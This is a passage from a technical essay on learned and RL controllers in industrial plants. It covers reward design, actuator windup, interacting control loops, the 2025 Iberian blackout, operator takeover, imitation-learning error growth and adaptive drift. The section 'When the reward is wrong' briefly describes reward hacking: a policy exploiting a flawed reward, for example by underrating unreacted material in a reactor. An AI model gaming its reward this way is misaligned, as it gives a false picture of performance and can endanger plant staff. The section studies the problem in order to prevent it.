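On the real machine, the policy kept the plasma stable in more than ten discharges while it was in control. In seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared 100 milliseconds of PID control with the 100 milliseconds of RL control that followed. Position errors were typically 1 to 5 millimetres under both, and the coil voltage was lower under RL every time. PID always went first, so the policy started with a plasma that PID had already steadied, which may explain part of the difference. In one discharge, the policy stayed in control while the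 plasma current was ramped down. The position drifted and its oscillations grew because the plasma no longer behaved like the model.

A trained policy can sometimes keep working when conditions change. According to NS Energy, the company Next Step Fusion trained a policy on a digital replica of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, and included instabilities and other deviations in the training. The policy controlled nine discharges and kept control of the plasma's position through a transition between two confinement modes. The company's chief executive declined to claim any improvement over existing control before peer review. These results support the view that policies can transfer from simulation for short periods under conditions close to the simulated ones, but a process plant has to run for months while its equipment wears and its feedstock changes.

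### When the reward is wrong

A policy can also exploit mistakes in the reward, which is called reward hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it in terms of situations where the programmed reward far exceeds the true one. Optimisation steers the policy towards such situations, just as it steers it towards overestimated commands. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from flawed training environments, whose bugs or omissions let the agent bypass the task. Engineers can fix a flawed reward by changing what it scores and a flawed environment by improving the simulator.

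In some reactors, operators gradually feed in a reactant and the reaction releases heat. If an engineer rewards production and penalises temperatures above 80 °C, a policy could learn to feed quickly and cool hard. But at low temperatures the reaction slows and unreacted material accumulates. *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction* (2018), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, warns that the lower temperature limit is therefore as critical as the upper one.

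Suppose that, if cooling failed, the heat from fully reacting the charge would raise the vessel's temperature by 150 °C. At 60 °C with 10% of the charge unreacted, the temperature could reach 75 °C. At 40 °C with half unreacted, it could reach 115 °C. A reward based only on the present temperature would rate both states as safe. A reward that also penalised unreacted material would distinguish them, but it would require an estimate of how much remained.

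The bulletin draws on a real runaway in the manufacture of a dye intermediate. According to teaching material from the University of Michigan (2021), the accumulated material alone may not have been enough to cause the runaway, and a second source of heat, such as a steam leak into the reactor's jacket, may have been necessary. A simulator that did not model steam leaks might therefore never have penalised the accumulation, even with a large penalty for runaway.

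It is also hard to decide how large the penalty should be. Kummer, in *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering*, discusses this question together with work by Fricz and colleagues (2026) on RL agents for reactors that can run away, and points to runaway criteria as a means of detection. Suppose that running hotter earns 5 more units per batch but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of runaway. With a penalty of 1,000 units, the expected loss is only 1 unit, so an agent that maximises average reward will run hotter. The penalty would have to exceed 5,000 units to deter it. Even then, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 training batches at the hotter setting include no runaway.

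Discounting weakens the penalty further. With one-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a runaway five hours after the decision that caused it counts for only 5% of its nominal penalty. A criterion that detects the loss of stability can help by moving the penalty closer to the cause. In the reactor described earlier, full cooling can no longer bring the temperature back once it is more than 10 °C above target, so the penalty should start before that point, because one that starts at 15 °C above target would apply only when no action can help.

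Some researchers try to avoid writing the whole reward by hand. *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (2026) derives it from experts' preferences and uses it to improve a controller that imitates MPC. This captures knowledge that is hard to put into a formula, but experts may also prefer behaviour that only looks safe, such as keeping the temperature low. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor* (Neto, Capron and colleagues, 2025) instead adds constraints based on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure whose decrease shows that the reactor is returning to its target. Whatever the method, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording real performance separately from the reward. For the reactor, that would include the amount of unreacted material and the distance from runaway.

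### RL against MPC

Comparisons between RL and MPC depend heavily on the quality of the MPC controller's model. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* compares three RL agents with a nonlinear MPC controller on a simulated polymerisation reactor, using 50 starting conditions. MPC had the shortest average batch time, but it used the simulator's exact equations, so its result is closer to an upper bound on performance than to what is achievable in a real plant. Among the RL agents, the one whose reward contained the most expert knowledge performed best.

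Comparing MPC with RL is fairer when MPC has a flawed model. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) made this comparison in five simulated tasks and tuned both kinds of controller systematically. For each task, they trained five agents with each of two RL algorithms. The table shows the better algorithm's average.

| Task | What the MPC model leaves out or gets wrong | MPC cost | Best RL cost |
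|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Random noise in the velocity | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Random noise in all states | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Friction and an uneven track | 104.2 | 96.3 |
| Stirred-tank reactor | Wrong reaction rates | 1,332 | 1,346 |
| Hovering drone | Air flow near the ground | 4.07 | 4.59 |

MPC performed better than RL in four of the five cases. To explain the pattern, Schulte and colleagues compared each MPC controller with one that knew every disturbance in advance. In the reactor, perfect knowledge would have lowered the cost function by only 0.3%, because the process is slow enough for feedback to correct for the wrong reaction rates. With noise in all states, it would have lowered the cost function by 88%, but a controller cannot learn to predict random noise. RL performed better on the uneven track, where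 the model's error substantially worsened control and could be predicted from the cart's state.

Even that win was over a basic MPC controller. The benchmark did not test MPC with the missing force added to its model, though an engineer could learn that force from data. It also did not measure how often each controller would violate a safety limit. For a slow process with a reasonable model, the results favour MPC. The case for RL is stronger where the model's errors are large and learnable, or where MPC can't compute its commands in time.

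The screening method takes about nine minutes for the reactor, compared with two and a half hours to tune and train the RL agents. But in a scaling test on a chain of masses and springs, it took more than two hours once there were ten measured outputs, and many process units have more than ten.

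## Action: actuator limits and loops that disturb one another

A decision affects the plant only if the equipment carries it out. Suppose a learned controller commands a valve to open to 85%. The control system limits the command to 80%, and friction stops the valve at 74%. A controller that tracks only its own output will continue as if the valve were at 85%.

### From command to movement

The simplest mismatch is saturation. A valve cannot open beyond 100%, so once it is fully open, a larger command has no effect and the loop has no feedback in that direction.

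Valves also have a maximum speed. A valve limited to 10 percentage points a minute can follow a command that swings by 5 points either way every six minutes. If the command swings by 30 points either way at the same period, the valve moves only 15 points either way and reverses a minute late. That delay adds 60 degrees of lag, which is the upper end of the usual range for a phase margin. The smaller movement also lowers the loop gain, which helps some loops but not those that need a minimum gain, such as a loop around an unstable reactor. Tests with small moves would not reveal the problem.

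A sticking valve can make a loop oscillate. Suppose a flow loop needs its valve at 50%, but friction holds the valve still until the command is one percentage point away from its position, and then the valve jumps to the commanded value. With the valve stuck at 49.5%, the flow is slightly low, so integral action raises the command by 0.1 points a minute. When the command reaches 50.5%, the valve jumps there and the flow is too high. The command then falls at the same rate, and ten minutes later the valve jumps back to 49.5%. The flow swings between the same two values every 20 minutes. Halving the integral action lengthens the period to 40 minutes but doesn't make the swings smaller, so an AI tuner that treats every oscillation as a sign of excessive gain would keep slowing the loop without stopping the oscillation. Plotting the measured valve position against the command would show the fault.

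Commands can also get lost in the network, or the control system can reject them because an operator has put the loop in manual. These failures distort any model trained on issued commands. In the steam-heated vessel described earlier, 1% more valve opening adds 0.5 °C within a minute. If one test move in five never reaches the valve, the fitted effect will be about 0.4 °C.

### Integrator windup

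Integral action keeps adding up the error while the valve is at its limit. Suppose cold feed holds the vessel 5 °C below its setpoint, and a controller with integral action alone has just opened the steam valve fully. Over the next 20 minutes it accumulates another 100 degree-minutes of error, which cannot open the valve any further. The feed then warms up and the vessel becomes 5 °C too hot. This opposite error reduces the accumulated total by 5 degree-minutes every minute, so the steam valve stays fully open for another 20 minutes before it starts to close. In a real vessel the temperature would keep climbing, which would shorten the wait but enlarge the overshoot.

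Proportional action responds to the change of sign immediately. In this example, a PI controller with an integral time of *T_I* minutes waits 20 − 2*T_I* minutes if *T_I* is less than 10, and does not wait if *T_I* is 10 or more. An integral time of 2 minutes therefore gives a wait of 16 minutes.

*Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) describes windup as a routine operating condition in robots. Windup may become more common in plants too, because an optimiser that pushes production towards its limits will often leave a valve fully open or fully closed.

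The simplest remedy is to stop accumulating while the command is at a limit, as *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does. With integral action alone, the valve then starts to close as soon as the error changes sign. Another standard remedy is back-calculation, which *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) traces to work by Fertik and Ross in 1967. It feeds the missing part of the command back into the integral term *I*:

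$$\frac{dI}{dt} = K_I\,e + \frac{u_{\text{actual}} - u_{\text{computed}}}{T_t}$$

Suppose the integral gain *K_I* is 0.1% of valve opening per degree-minute. Without protection, the computed command in the example reaches 110%. With a correction time *T_t* of 2 minutes, it levels off at 101%, and the valve starts to close 1.4 minutes after the error changes sign.

A calculated *u*_actual can account for the limits on the valve's range and speed, but detecting a sticking valve or a lost command requires measuring the valve's position.

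### Windup in learned controllers

A learned controller can have the same fault. Some policies have an explicit integral term, like the one that improved tracking on the EXL-50U tokamak, and that term needs the same protection as a PID controller's. A recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next, may learn to add up past errors because doing so removes lasting offsets. If the simulator never held a valve at its limit for 20 minutes, training did not teach the network to stop adding up errors in that situation.

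A related error occurs when the policy's history contains the commands it issued rather than the valves' measured positions. Suppose a tank's level reading is three minutes old, and throughout that time the policy has commanded outflow to exceed inflow by 0.4 cubic metres a minute. If the tank's floor area is 2 square metres, the policy would infer that the level has fallen by 60 centimetres. But if the valve was already fully open and outflow exceeded inflow by only 0.1 cubic metres a minute, the level has fallen by 15 centimetres. The policy's estimate is 45 centimetres too low, and it may start to close the valve while the tank is still too full. Engineers can prevent this by recording measured valve positions in the history and by including saturated and stuck valves in training.

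Both arguments follow from how such controllers work, but the experimental evidence concerns a different effect, which arises during training. In *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021) trained policies to guide a simulated space shuttle during re-entry. Their training method draws each action at random around an average supplied by the network, and this average can drift beyond the permitted range. They call this "action windup", and penalizing it raised the average reward. If the average command to a valve were 130%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, only about one command in 740 would fall below 100%, so training would provide almost no information about partial openings.

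### Two controllers that are stable alone

Now let two vessels share a steam line. Each has a controller that acts once a minute and changes its own vessel's temperature by 1.4 times the error. This overshoots, but an error of 10 °C becomes −4 °C, then 1.6 °C, and soon disappears. Opening either valve also lowers the pressure in the shared line, which cools the other vessel by half as much as it warms its own. For temperature errors *x*₁ and *x*₂,

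$$x_1^+ = x_1 - 1.4\,x_1 + 0.7\,x_2, \qquad x_2^+ = x_2 - 1.4\,x_2 + 0.7\,x_1.$$

The table starts with vessel 1 10 °C above its setpoint. In the last two columns, the second controller corrects only 14% of its error each minute.

| Minute | Vessel 1, other valve fixed (°C) | Vessel 1, both fast (°C) | Vessel 2, both fast (°C) | Vessel 1, second slow (°C) | Vessel 2, second slow (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
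| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | −4.0 | −4.0 | 7.0 | −4.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 6.5 | −5.6 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −6.5 | 6.8 | −0.6 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 7.4 | −7.3 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −8.0 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 8.9 | −8.9 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

When one vessel is too hot and the other is too cold by the same amount, each controller's correction also moves the other vessel toward its target temperature. Together the corrections are 2.1 times the error, so they overshoot and the swings grow by 10% a minute. Slowing the second controller makes the pair stable, but errors in vessel 2 then last much longer.

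The neighbouring controller also changes how the plant responds to a learning system's actions. Suppose a fast controller holds vessel 2 at a constant temperature. Whenever valve 1 opens, that controller opens its own valve, which cancels a quarter of valve 1's effect on vessel 1. If a policy that operates valve 1 is trained under those conditions, and an operator later puts the neighbouring controller in manual, valve 1 will have a third more effect on vessel 1 than it did in training.

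Connections between units matter in the same way. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) describes voltage oscillations on the eastern US grid on 6 April 2026. They appeared after a line near several solar plants went out of service, and died out when the line returned. The initial analysis suggests that the interaction between the plants' controllers and the weakened grid had become unstable.

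### Setpoints that change too fast

An AI above the basic controllers can cause an oscillation by correcting the same error more than once. Suppose a lower loop takes three minutes to carry out a new setpoint and, for simplicity, the whole change appears at the end of that time. If an AI optimiser changes the setpoint every minute by 0.8 times the current error, the equation is the same as for the tank with a two-minute delay, and the swings grow. An initial error of 10 units becomes −15.6 after six minutes. If the optimiser instead waits three minutes between changes, the error falls to 2 after three minutes and 0.4 after six. Skogestad's spacing of 4 to 10 between layers is wider than this example needs, but the margin is useful because real loops settle gradually and may slow as equipment wears.

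### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, automatic controls, protective devices and operators' actions combined to black out mainland Spain and Portugal. The European expert panel identified no AI system among the causes. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe, driven by overvoltage.

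Grid voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing net work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it, such as a lightly loaded high-voltage line, raises the voltage.

The trouble began half an hour earlier with two oscillations in the grid. According to slides from EPRG (2026), an energy policy group at Cambridge, malfunctioning controls at one solar plant caused the first. Operators cut exports to France and switched 11 lines back in. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that damping rose from near zero to about 6% for the first oscillation and 4% for the second, and both died out. But the lines were now more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) during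 the oscillations, because the voltage was low at times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
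| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France disconnect |

The renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output whatever the voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that at a power factor of 0.98, the 500 MW reduction removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption. The Granada trip removed another 165 megavars. Each overvoltage trip protected the equipment behind it but raised the voltage elsewhere on the grid, causing further trips. Albustami and Taha treat voltage control as negative feedback and these trips as positive feedback, and the outcome depended on which acted faster.

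The positive feedback was much faster. Overvoltage relays can act within a second, while automatic transformer adjustments typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step. Operators connected shunt reactors by hand, and about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, and in this event disconnecting load helped to raise the voltage.

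The panel named no single cause. Some conventional generators supplied less voltage support than the rules required, and some protective relays tripped at lower voltages than the rules allowed. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia (rotating mass) would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid. Interaction between control loops contributed to the failure, and it became dangerous because the margins were already small.

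A process plant is vulnerable in the same way if several boilers feed one steam line. When one boiler trips, the others take up its load and may trip too, so testing each boiler's protection separately is not enough. The blackout is also a reason to limit how fast an AI may change setpoints. ENTSO-E found that generators without such limits could change their output, and with it the voltage, about as abruptly as a switching operation.

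### The operator in the loop

The Iberian operators stopped both oscillations, but doing so used up some of the voltage margin. A person who takes over from an AI faces a similar problem, often with less time to understand the plant's condition. In the unstable reactor described earlier, a temperature error grows by about 10% a minute if the controller freezes, and once the error exceeds 10 °C, full cooling can no longer recover the reactor. An alarm set at an error of 3 °C leaves the operator 12 minutes to notice, diagnose and act, while one set at 8 °C leaves just over 2. Because a controller can hold the temperature steady until it has almost no cooling in reserve, an alarm on the remaining valve travel would give earlier warning than one on temperature.

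Control-room experiments show that AI advice can help operators. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) studied 47 participants in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some with AI recommendations and some without. The recommendations improved performance and reduced workload. The abstract also reports an increase in situational awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what the plant is doing, but the introduction warns of a possible reduction and of over-reliance. The paper also summarises an experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012) with 32 graduate students, in which a support system for nuclear plant procedures reduced errors and decision time by 25% each. Both experiments tested advice to people already handling the problem, so neither shows how quickly an operator can take over after hours of automatic control.

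Abbas and colleagues also propose that automation should step in when it detects that the operator is overloaded or predicts that the operator will fail. Their model used plant and interaction records to predict with 95.8% accuracy whether a participant would handle an upset. Control would then shift when the operator is under the most strain, and the operator and the AI could issue conflicting commands. If an operator lowers a setpoint and the AI restores it a minute later, the operator may conclude that the equipment has failed. The control system should therefore accept commands from only one of them at a time, show clearly which one has control, and signal to the AI when its commands no longer take effect.

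Operators also lose practice. On the ENEOS distillation column, they used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. Autonomous control removes that routine work and leaves them the rare situations the AI cannot handle. Comparing two groups in a simulator cannot show how fast skill fades over months, so a plant has to measure it through regular manual operation or drills. After the blackout, the expert panel recommended regular joint drills for grid operators and power producers, including tests of their response times.

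Switching between AI and manual control can upset the plant. Suppose the AI holds the vessel's steam valve at 40%, but the manual station still has an old setting of 65%. Switching to manual opens the valve by 25 points and heats the vessel by 12.5 °C in the first minute. To avoid the jump, the inactive station continuously copies the actual valve position, so manual control starts at 40%. A PID controller can match the valve position by adjusting its integral term, but a learned policy may have no such term. If the policy's output is 52% when it takes control back, the control system can subtract 12 points at first and remove that correction over 20 minutes, which adds only 0.6 points a minute to the valve's movement.

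## Learning in operation: controllers that change their own data

When a learned controller replaces an operator or an older controller, its commands determine which states the plant visits, so its own errors can cause distribution shift. Suppose a network learned from records in which an operator kept a tank's level between 1.9 and 2.1 metres. A single command that lets the level reach 2.15 metres puts the tank in a state that the training records don't include.

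Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) describes an unstable plant whose sensor is exact throughout its working range except at a single value, where it reads zero. That error adds nothing to the average, but a setpoint change can take the plant to exactly that value. The controller then computes the wrong command, and the plant leaves the range in which the sensor works.

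### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, such as an operator or a slow but accurate optimiser. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed what the copying errors can cost. Let ε be the probability that the policy's command differs from the expert's, measured in the states that the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost *J* over *T* steps satisfies

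$$J(\text{policy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

For an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 10. It would be only *T*ε, or 0.1, if each mistake spoiled only its own step, but a mistake can also spoil later steps. If the policy never recovers from its first mistake, for example, a first mistake at step 20 also spoils the 80 steps after it. On average, such a policy spoils about 4.9 steps per run, which is about half the bound.

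*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most *u*, the policy's extra cost is at most *uT*ε, which grows only in proportion to *T*. With *u* = 3, this bound is 0.3 in the example. But ε is now the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits, which cannot be measured from the expert's records.

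Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing data. The expert first runs the system, and the algorithm trains a policy on the records. The policy then runs the system while the expert notes the right command for each state it reaches. The algorithm adds these corrections to the existing data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and repeats the cycle. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A policy trained only on the human expert's laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With DAgger and one new lap per cycle, the kart stopped falling off after 15 cycles.

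A plant cannot be allowed to fail repeatedly while the policy learns, so the early cycles should run in a simulator. DAgger also allows the expert to keep control part of the time. Running the policy in advisory mode is no substitute for giving it control, because the plant then reaches the states that the operators' commands lead to, not the ones the policy's commands would. Corrections are easiest to obtain if the expert is an MPC controller, which can compute the right command for any recorded state overnight.

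### Continuous commands

Ross and Bagnell's bound counts commands that differ from the expert's. A valve opening is a continuous number, so a learned policy almost never matches it exactly, which puts the error rate close to 1 and makes the bound useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures the size of the errors instead. It shows that even if the plant is stable both by itself and under the expert, there are cases in which the error of any smooth, deterministic policy learned from the expert's records alone grows by at least 5% a step, or a factor of about 130 over 100 steps. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is.

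The proof uses two plants that look identical in the expert's records. The records contain no deviations in one direction, so they don't show how to correct one. Let *a* be the policy's response in that direction. For one choice of the paper's parameter, if the policy matches the expert everywhere else, each step multiplies a deviation by 1.5 + *a* in one plant and by *a* − 0.875 in the other. The deviation dies out in the first plant only if *a* is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in the second only if *a* is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of *a* works for both.

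In simulations of this construction, the policy performed worse in operation as training progressed, while its error on held-out records fell. Random commands did better than every learned policy because the plant settles by itself unless something pushes it systematically. This is a worst case, and it depends on the policy being learned without knowledge of the plant's dynamics. An engineer with a sound plant model could reject any policy that destabilises the plant.

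Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that a simple change removes the growth in error for plants that are stable without control. The policy issues a sequence of commands and carries them all out before it reads the state again. If the sequence is long enough for deviations to fade, the error in operation stays within a fixed multiple of the training error, however long the run. Planning a sequence but applying only its first command, as in MPC, does not have this effect.

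The analysis assumes a plant without disturbances, but a controller that does not check a vessel's temperature for ten minutes will not respond to cold feed entering during that time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fast controller underneath the policy also stabilises the system the policy acts on. In a process plant, this favours policies that output setpoints over policies that move valves directly.

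Such sequences don't help with unstable plants, such as a reactor prone to runaway. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that on these plants the error can double at every step, whatever the learning method, if the method has only the expert's ordinary records. To remedy this, the control system adds small random changes to the commands while the expert runs the plant, but records the commands the expert intended. The records then show how the expert corrects small deviations. Like any test signal, the changes make the plant somewhat less steady, but the method needs only one round of data collection and never puts a partly trained policy in control.

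### Lippi's three errors

In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) divides the problem into three errors. The closed-loop identification error is the bias a network learns from data recorded under feedback. The action error is the performance lost when the frozen network's commands move the plant away from the data the network was trained on. The tracking error remains if the network keeps learning, because the best parameters change as the plant's state changes.

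For small deviations, the shift that a frozen network causes is approximately

$$\Delta x \approx (I-\Phi)^{-1}\Lambda\,\tilde\theta.$$

Here θ̃ is the error in the network's parameters, Λ converts it into a change in the next state, and Φ is the part of a deviation that remains one step later. For a plant with one state variable, all three can be ordinary numbers. Suppose the parameter error holds the steam valve of the heated vessel 1% too far open, which adds 0.5 °C a minute. If an existing controller halves every deviation each minute, Φ is 0.5 and the temperature settles 1 °C too high. If the controller removes only a tenth of the deviation each minute, Φ is 0.9 and the temperature settles 5 °C too high. Near the best operating point, the extra cost grows with the square of the shift, so it is 25 times as high in the second case.

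Lippi tested the idea on a simulated exoskeleton joint that is unstable without control, and more unstable at large angles. A conventional controller ran throughout to stabilise the joint, and an eight-neuron network added a correction. The network learned from 150 samples of a movement of 0.3 radians either way, in which the nonlinear effect was at most 0.004 radians per step and the noise was about 0.025. Lippi then switched to a larger movement. With the network frozen, the joint diverged in 64 of 100 runs.

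| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With frozen network | 0.122 |
| With network that keeps learning, in limited steps | 0.0044 |
| The same, learning too slowly | 0.71 |
| The same, learning too fast and without the limit | 19.3 |
| Classical adaptive controller | 0.0062 |

The first five rows show averages for only the 36 runs in which the frozen network stayed stable. The frozen network therefore appears to beat the conventional controller, although it lost control of the joint in most runs.

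The experiment also does not isolate the action error. The larger movement would have taken any controller into unfamiliar states, so the 64% combines the network's own effect with that of a new task. The formula predicts only a bounded shift. Lippi attributes the divergence to the nonlinear region, where the formula does not apply, and acknowledges that the analysis is local. The simulation has one joint and no hardware, and the classical controller came close to the best network. It shows that a frozen network can fail badly in a loop, but it is little evidence of how often that would happen in a plant.

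Lippi's remedy is to make the controller learn much more slowly than the plant responds. If the loss has curvature *L* and the learning rate is η, each update multiplies the remaining parameter error by 1 − η*L*, so η must stay below 2/*L* for the error to shrink. *L* is too hard to compute during operation, so Lippi caps the size of the gradient instead.

### Retraining on self-produced data

Many machine-learning teams respond to distribution shift by retraining on recent data. If the model influences those data, retraining forms a second, slower feedback loop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative if they affect the outcome they predict. A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

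Suppose a model forecasts how many degrees a batch will overshoot its target temperature, and the controller adds cooling in proportion to the forecast. Without extra cooling the overshoot is 8 °C, and each degree of forecast lowers the overshoot by *s* degrees. A forecast of *p* leads to an actual overshoot of 8 − *sp*, which becomes the next model's forecast.

| Model | Forecast, *s* = 0.5 (°C) | Actual (°C) | Forecast, *s* = 1.25 (°C) | Actual (°C) |
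|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 10.5 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | −5.1 | 14.4 |

With *s* = 0.5 the forecasts settle at 5.3 °C, and with *s* = 1.25 they swing more widely with each retraining. Collecting more batches before each retraining would not help, because every model already fits its training data perfectly. *Performative Prediction* gives a general condition for the forecasts to settle, which is that the data must shift by less than γ/β per unit change in the model, where γ is the smallest curvature of the loss and β limits how fast its gradient changes. For squared error in this example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is *s* < 1.

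Convergence does not guarantee good control. At *s* = 0.5 the final forecast is exactly right, and every batch still overshoots by 5.3 °C.

Keeping old data can make retraining more stable. If each model learned equally from all periods since the start, as in DAgger, the forecasts at *s* = 1.25 would be 8, 3, 3.4 and 3.5 °C, settling towards a final value of 3.6 °C. But the model would respond slowly to real changes, such as a fouled cooling jacket, because after two years of monthly retraining the latest month would supply only 4% of the data.

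*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) separates updating a model from deploying it, because only deployment shifts the data. The paper finds that whether to deploy after every update or to wait depends on how strongly the model affects its data.

These results apply only partly to plants. The proof in *Performative Prediction* assumes a loss that curves upwards in the model's parameters, which neural networks rarely have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The basic theory also assumes that the data settle as soon as a model is deployed, but a plant may take days to settle. *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) extends the idea to linear plants whose dynamics change with the control policy. The condition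 for a stable solution then depends on how these changes add up over the control period.

### Drift in a calm plant

Continuous adaptation, which updates the controller after every measurement, can fail in its own way after weeks of good control. When the plant is calm, its data lack persistent excitation, and noise can then move the parameters without visibly affecting the plant.

Take the tank with a one-minute delay, which is stable as long as its gain *K* is below 1. Suppose *K* starts at 0.4 and an adaptive rule raises it after every reading, on the reasoning that a large error calls for a stronger response:

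$$K \leftarrow K + \gamma y^2$$

where *y* is the measured level error in centimetres and γ is 0.000005. The instrument has random errors of 1 centimetre, and nothing else disturbs the tank. Because *y*² is never negative, the noise always pushes *K* upwards. On average, *K* rises by 2γ/[(1 − *K*)(2 + *K*)] a minute.

| Day | Gain *K* | Typical movement of the true level (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
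| 16 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| 28 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 31 | 0.90 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 1.00 | Growing |

For four weeks the level moves by less than 2 centimetres. Once *K* passes 1, the swings become large within hours and raise *K* further. The learning is slow by any reasonable standard, since *K* changes by about a hundredth a day at first. A smaller γ would only postpone the failure. Lippi's simulation could not show this failure because the joint was always moving.

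Controllers that estimate a plant model can fail, recover and fail again, a pattern control engineers call bursting. Suppose such a controller runs the heated vessel, where opening the valve 1% further actually adds 0.5 °C, and its estimate of this effect drifts down to 0.2 °C during a calm period. It then moves the valve 2.5 times too far, so each minute the error changes sign and becomes 1.35 times as large. An error of 0.1 °C grows past 10 °C after 16 minutes. The swings provide informative data, which improves the estimate and steadies the vessel until the estimate drifts again.

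### Rohrs's counterexamples and the X-15

Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein published the best-known demonstration of such drift in 1985. The adaptive controllers they examined had correct proofs of stability, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's order. Their example plant behaved almost like a first-order lag, but it also had a fast, well-damped response that the design ignored, so the proofs did not cover it. The gain could rise without limit if the reference signal oscillated at certain frequencies, or if a persistent disturbance at any frequency, even a constant one, acted on the output. In their main example the right feedback gain was 1, and the ignored response made the loop unstable at about 17.

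The X-15 accident of 15 November 1967 is a less direct case. The rocket aircraft's adaptive system raised its gains until a small oscillation appeared, then held them near that point. This had worked on most of the aircraft's 64 earlier flights. On the 65th, according to NASA's account, an electrical disturbance distracted the pilot, Michael Adams, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin, but the control system went into a sustained pitch oscillation and did not lower its gain as the air became denser. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. The spin came first, and the gain had not crept up during a calm period. The accident shows that an adaptation rule can stop working when the control surfaces are already moving as fast as they can.

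Modern adaptive control limits drift in several ways. Lippi mentions robust bounds and low-pass filtering in two established methods, model reference adaptive control and L1 adaptive control. In the tank, capping *K* at 0.5 would keep the gain to at most half the stability limit, but if the delay grew to two minutes, the limit would fall to 0.618 and most of that margin would be gone. Another remedy, leakage, pulls *K* back towards 0.4. If it removes 0.008% of the difference each minute, *K* settles at 0.5, but if the instrument's noise becomes more than about 1.4 times as strong, the pull is too weak to stop *K* from drifting to instability. Ignoring errors below 3 centimetres would cut the initial drift to about 9% without stopping it. A hard cap is the most dependable of these measures, provided engineers set it for the longest delay they expect. Pausing adaptation whenever the signals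 are too weak to be informative also helps.

### Frozen, retrained or adaptive

| Approach | Failure it invites | Early sign | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The plant moves outside the training data, and nothing updates the model | More time in states that are rare in the training data | Limited authority over the plant, with a conventional controller underneath |
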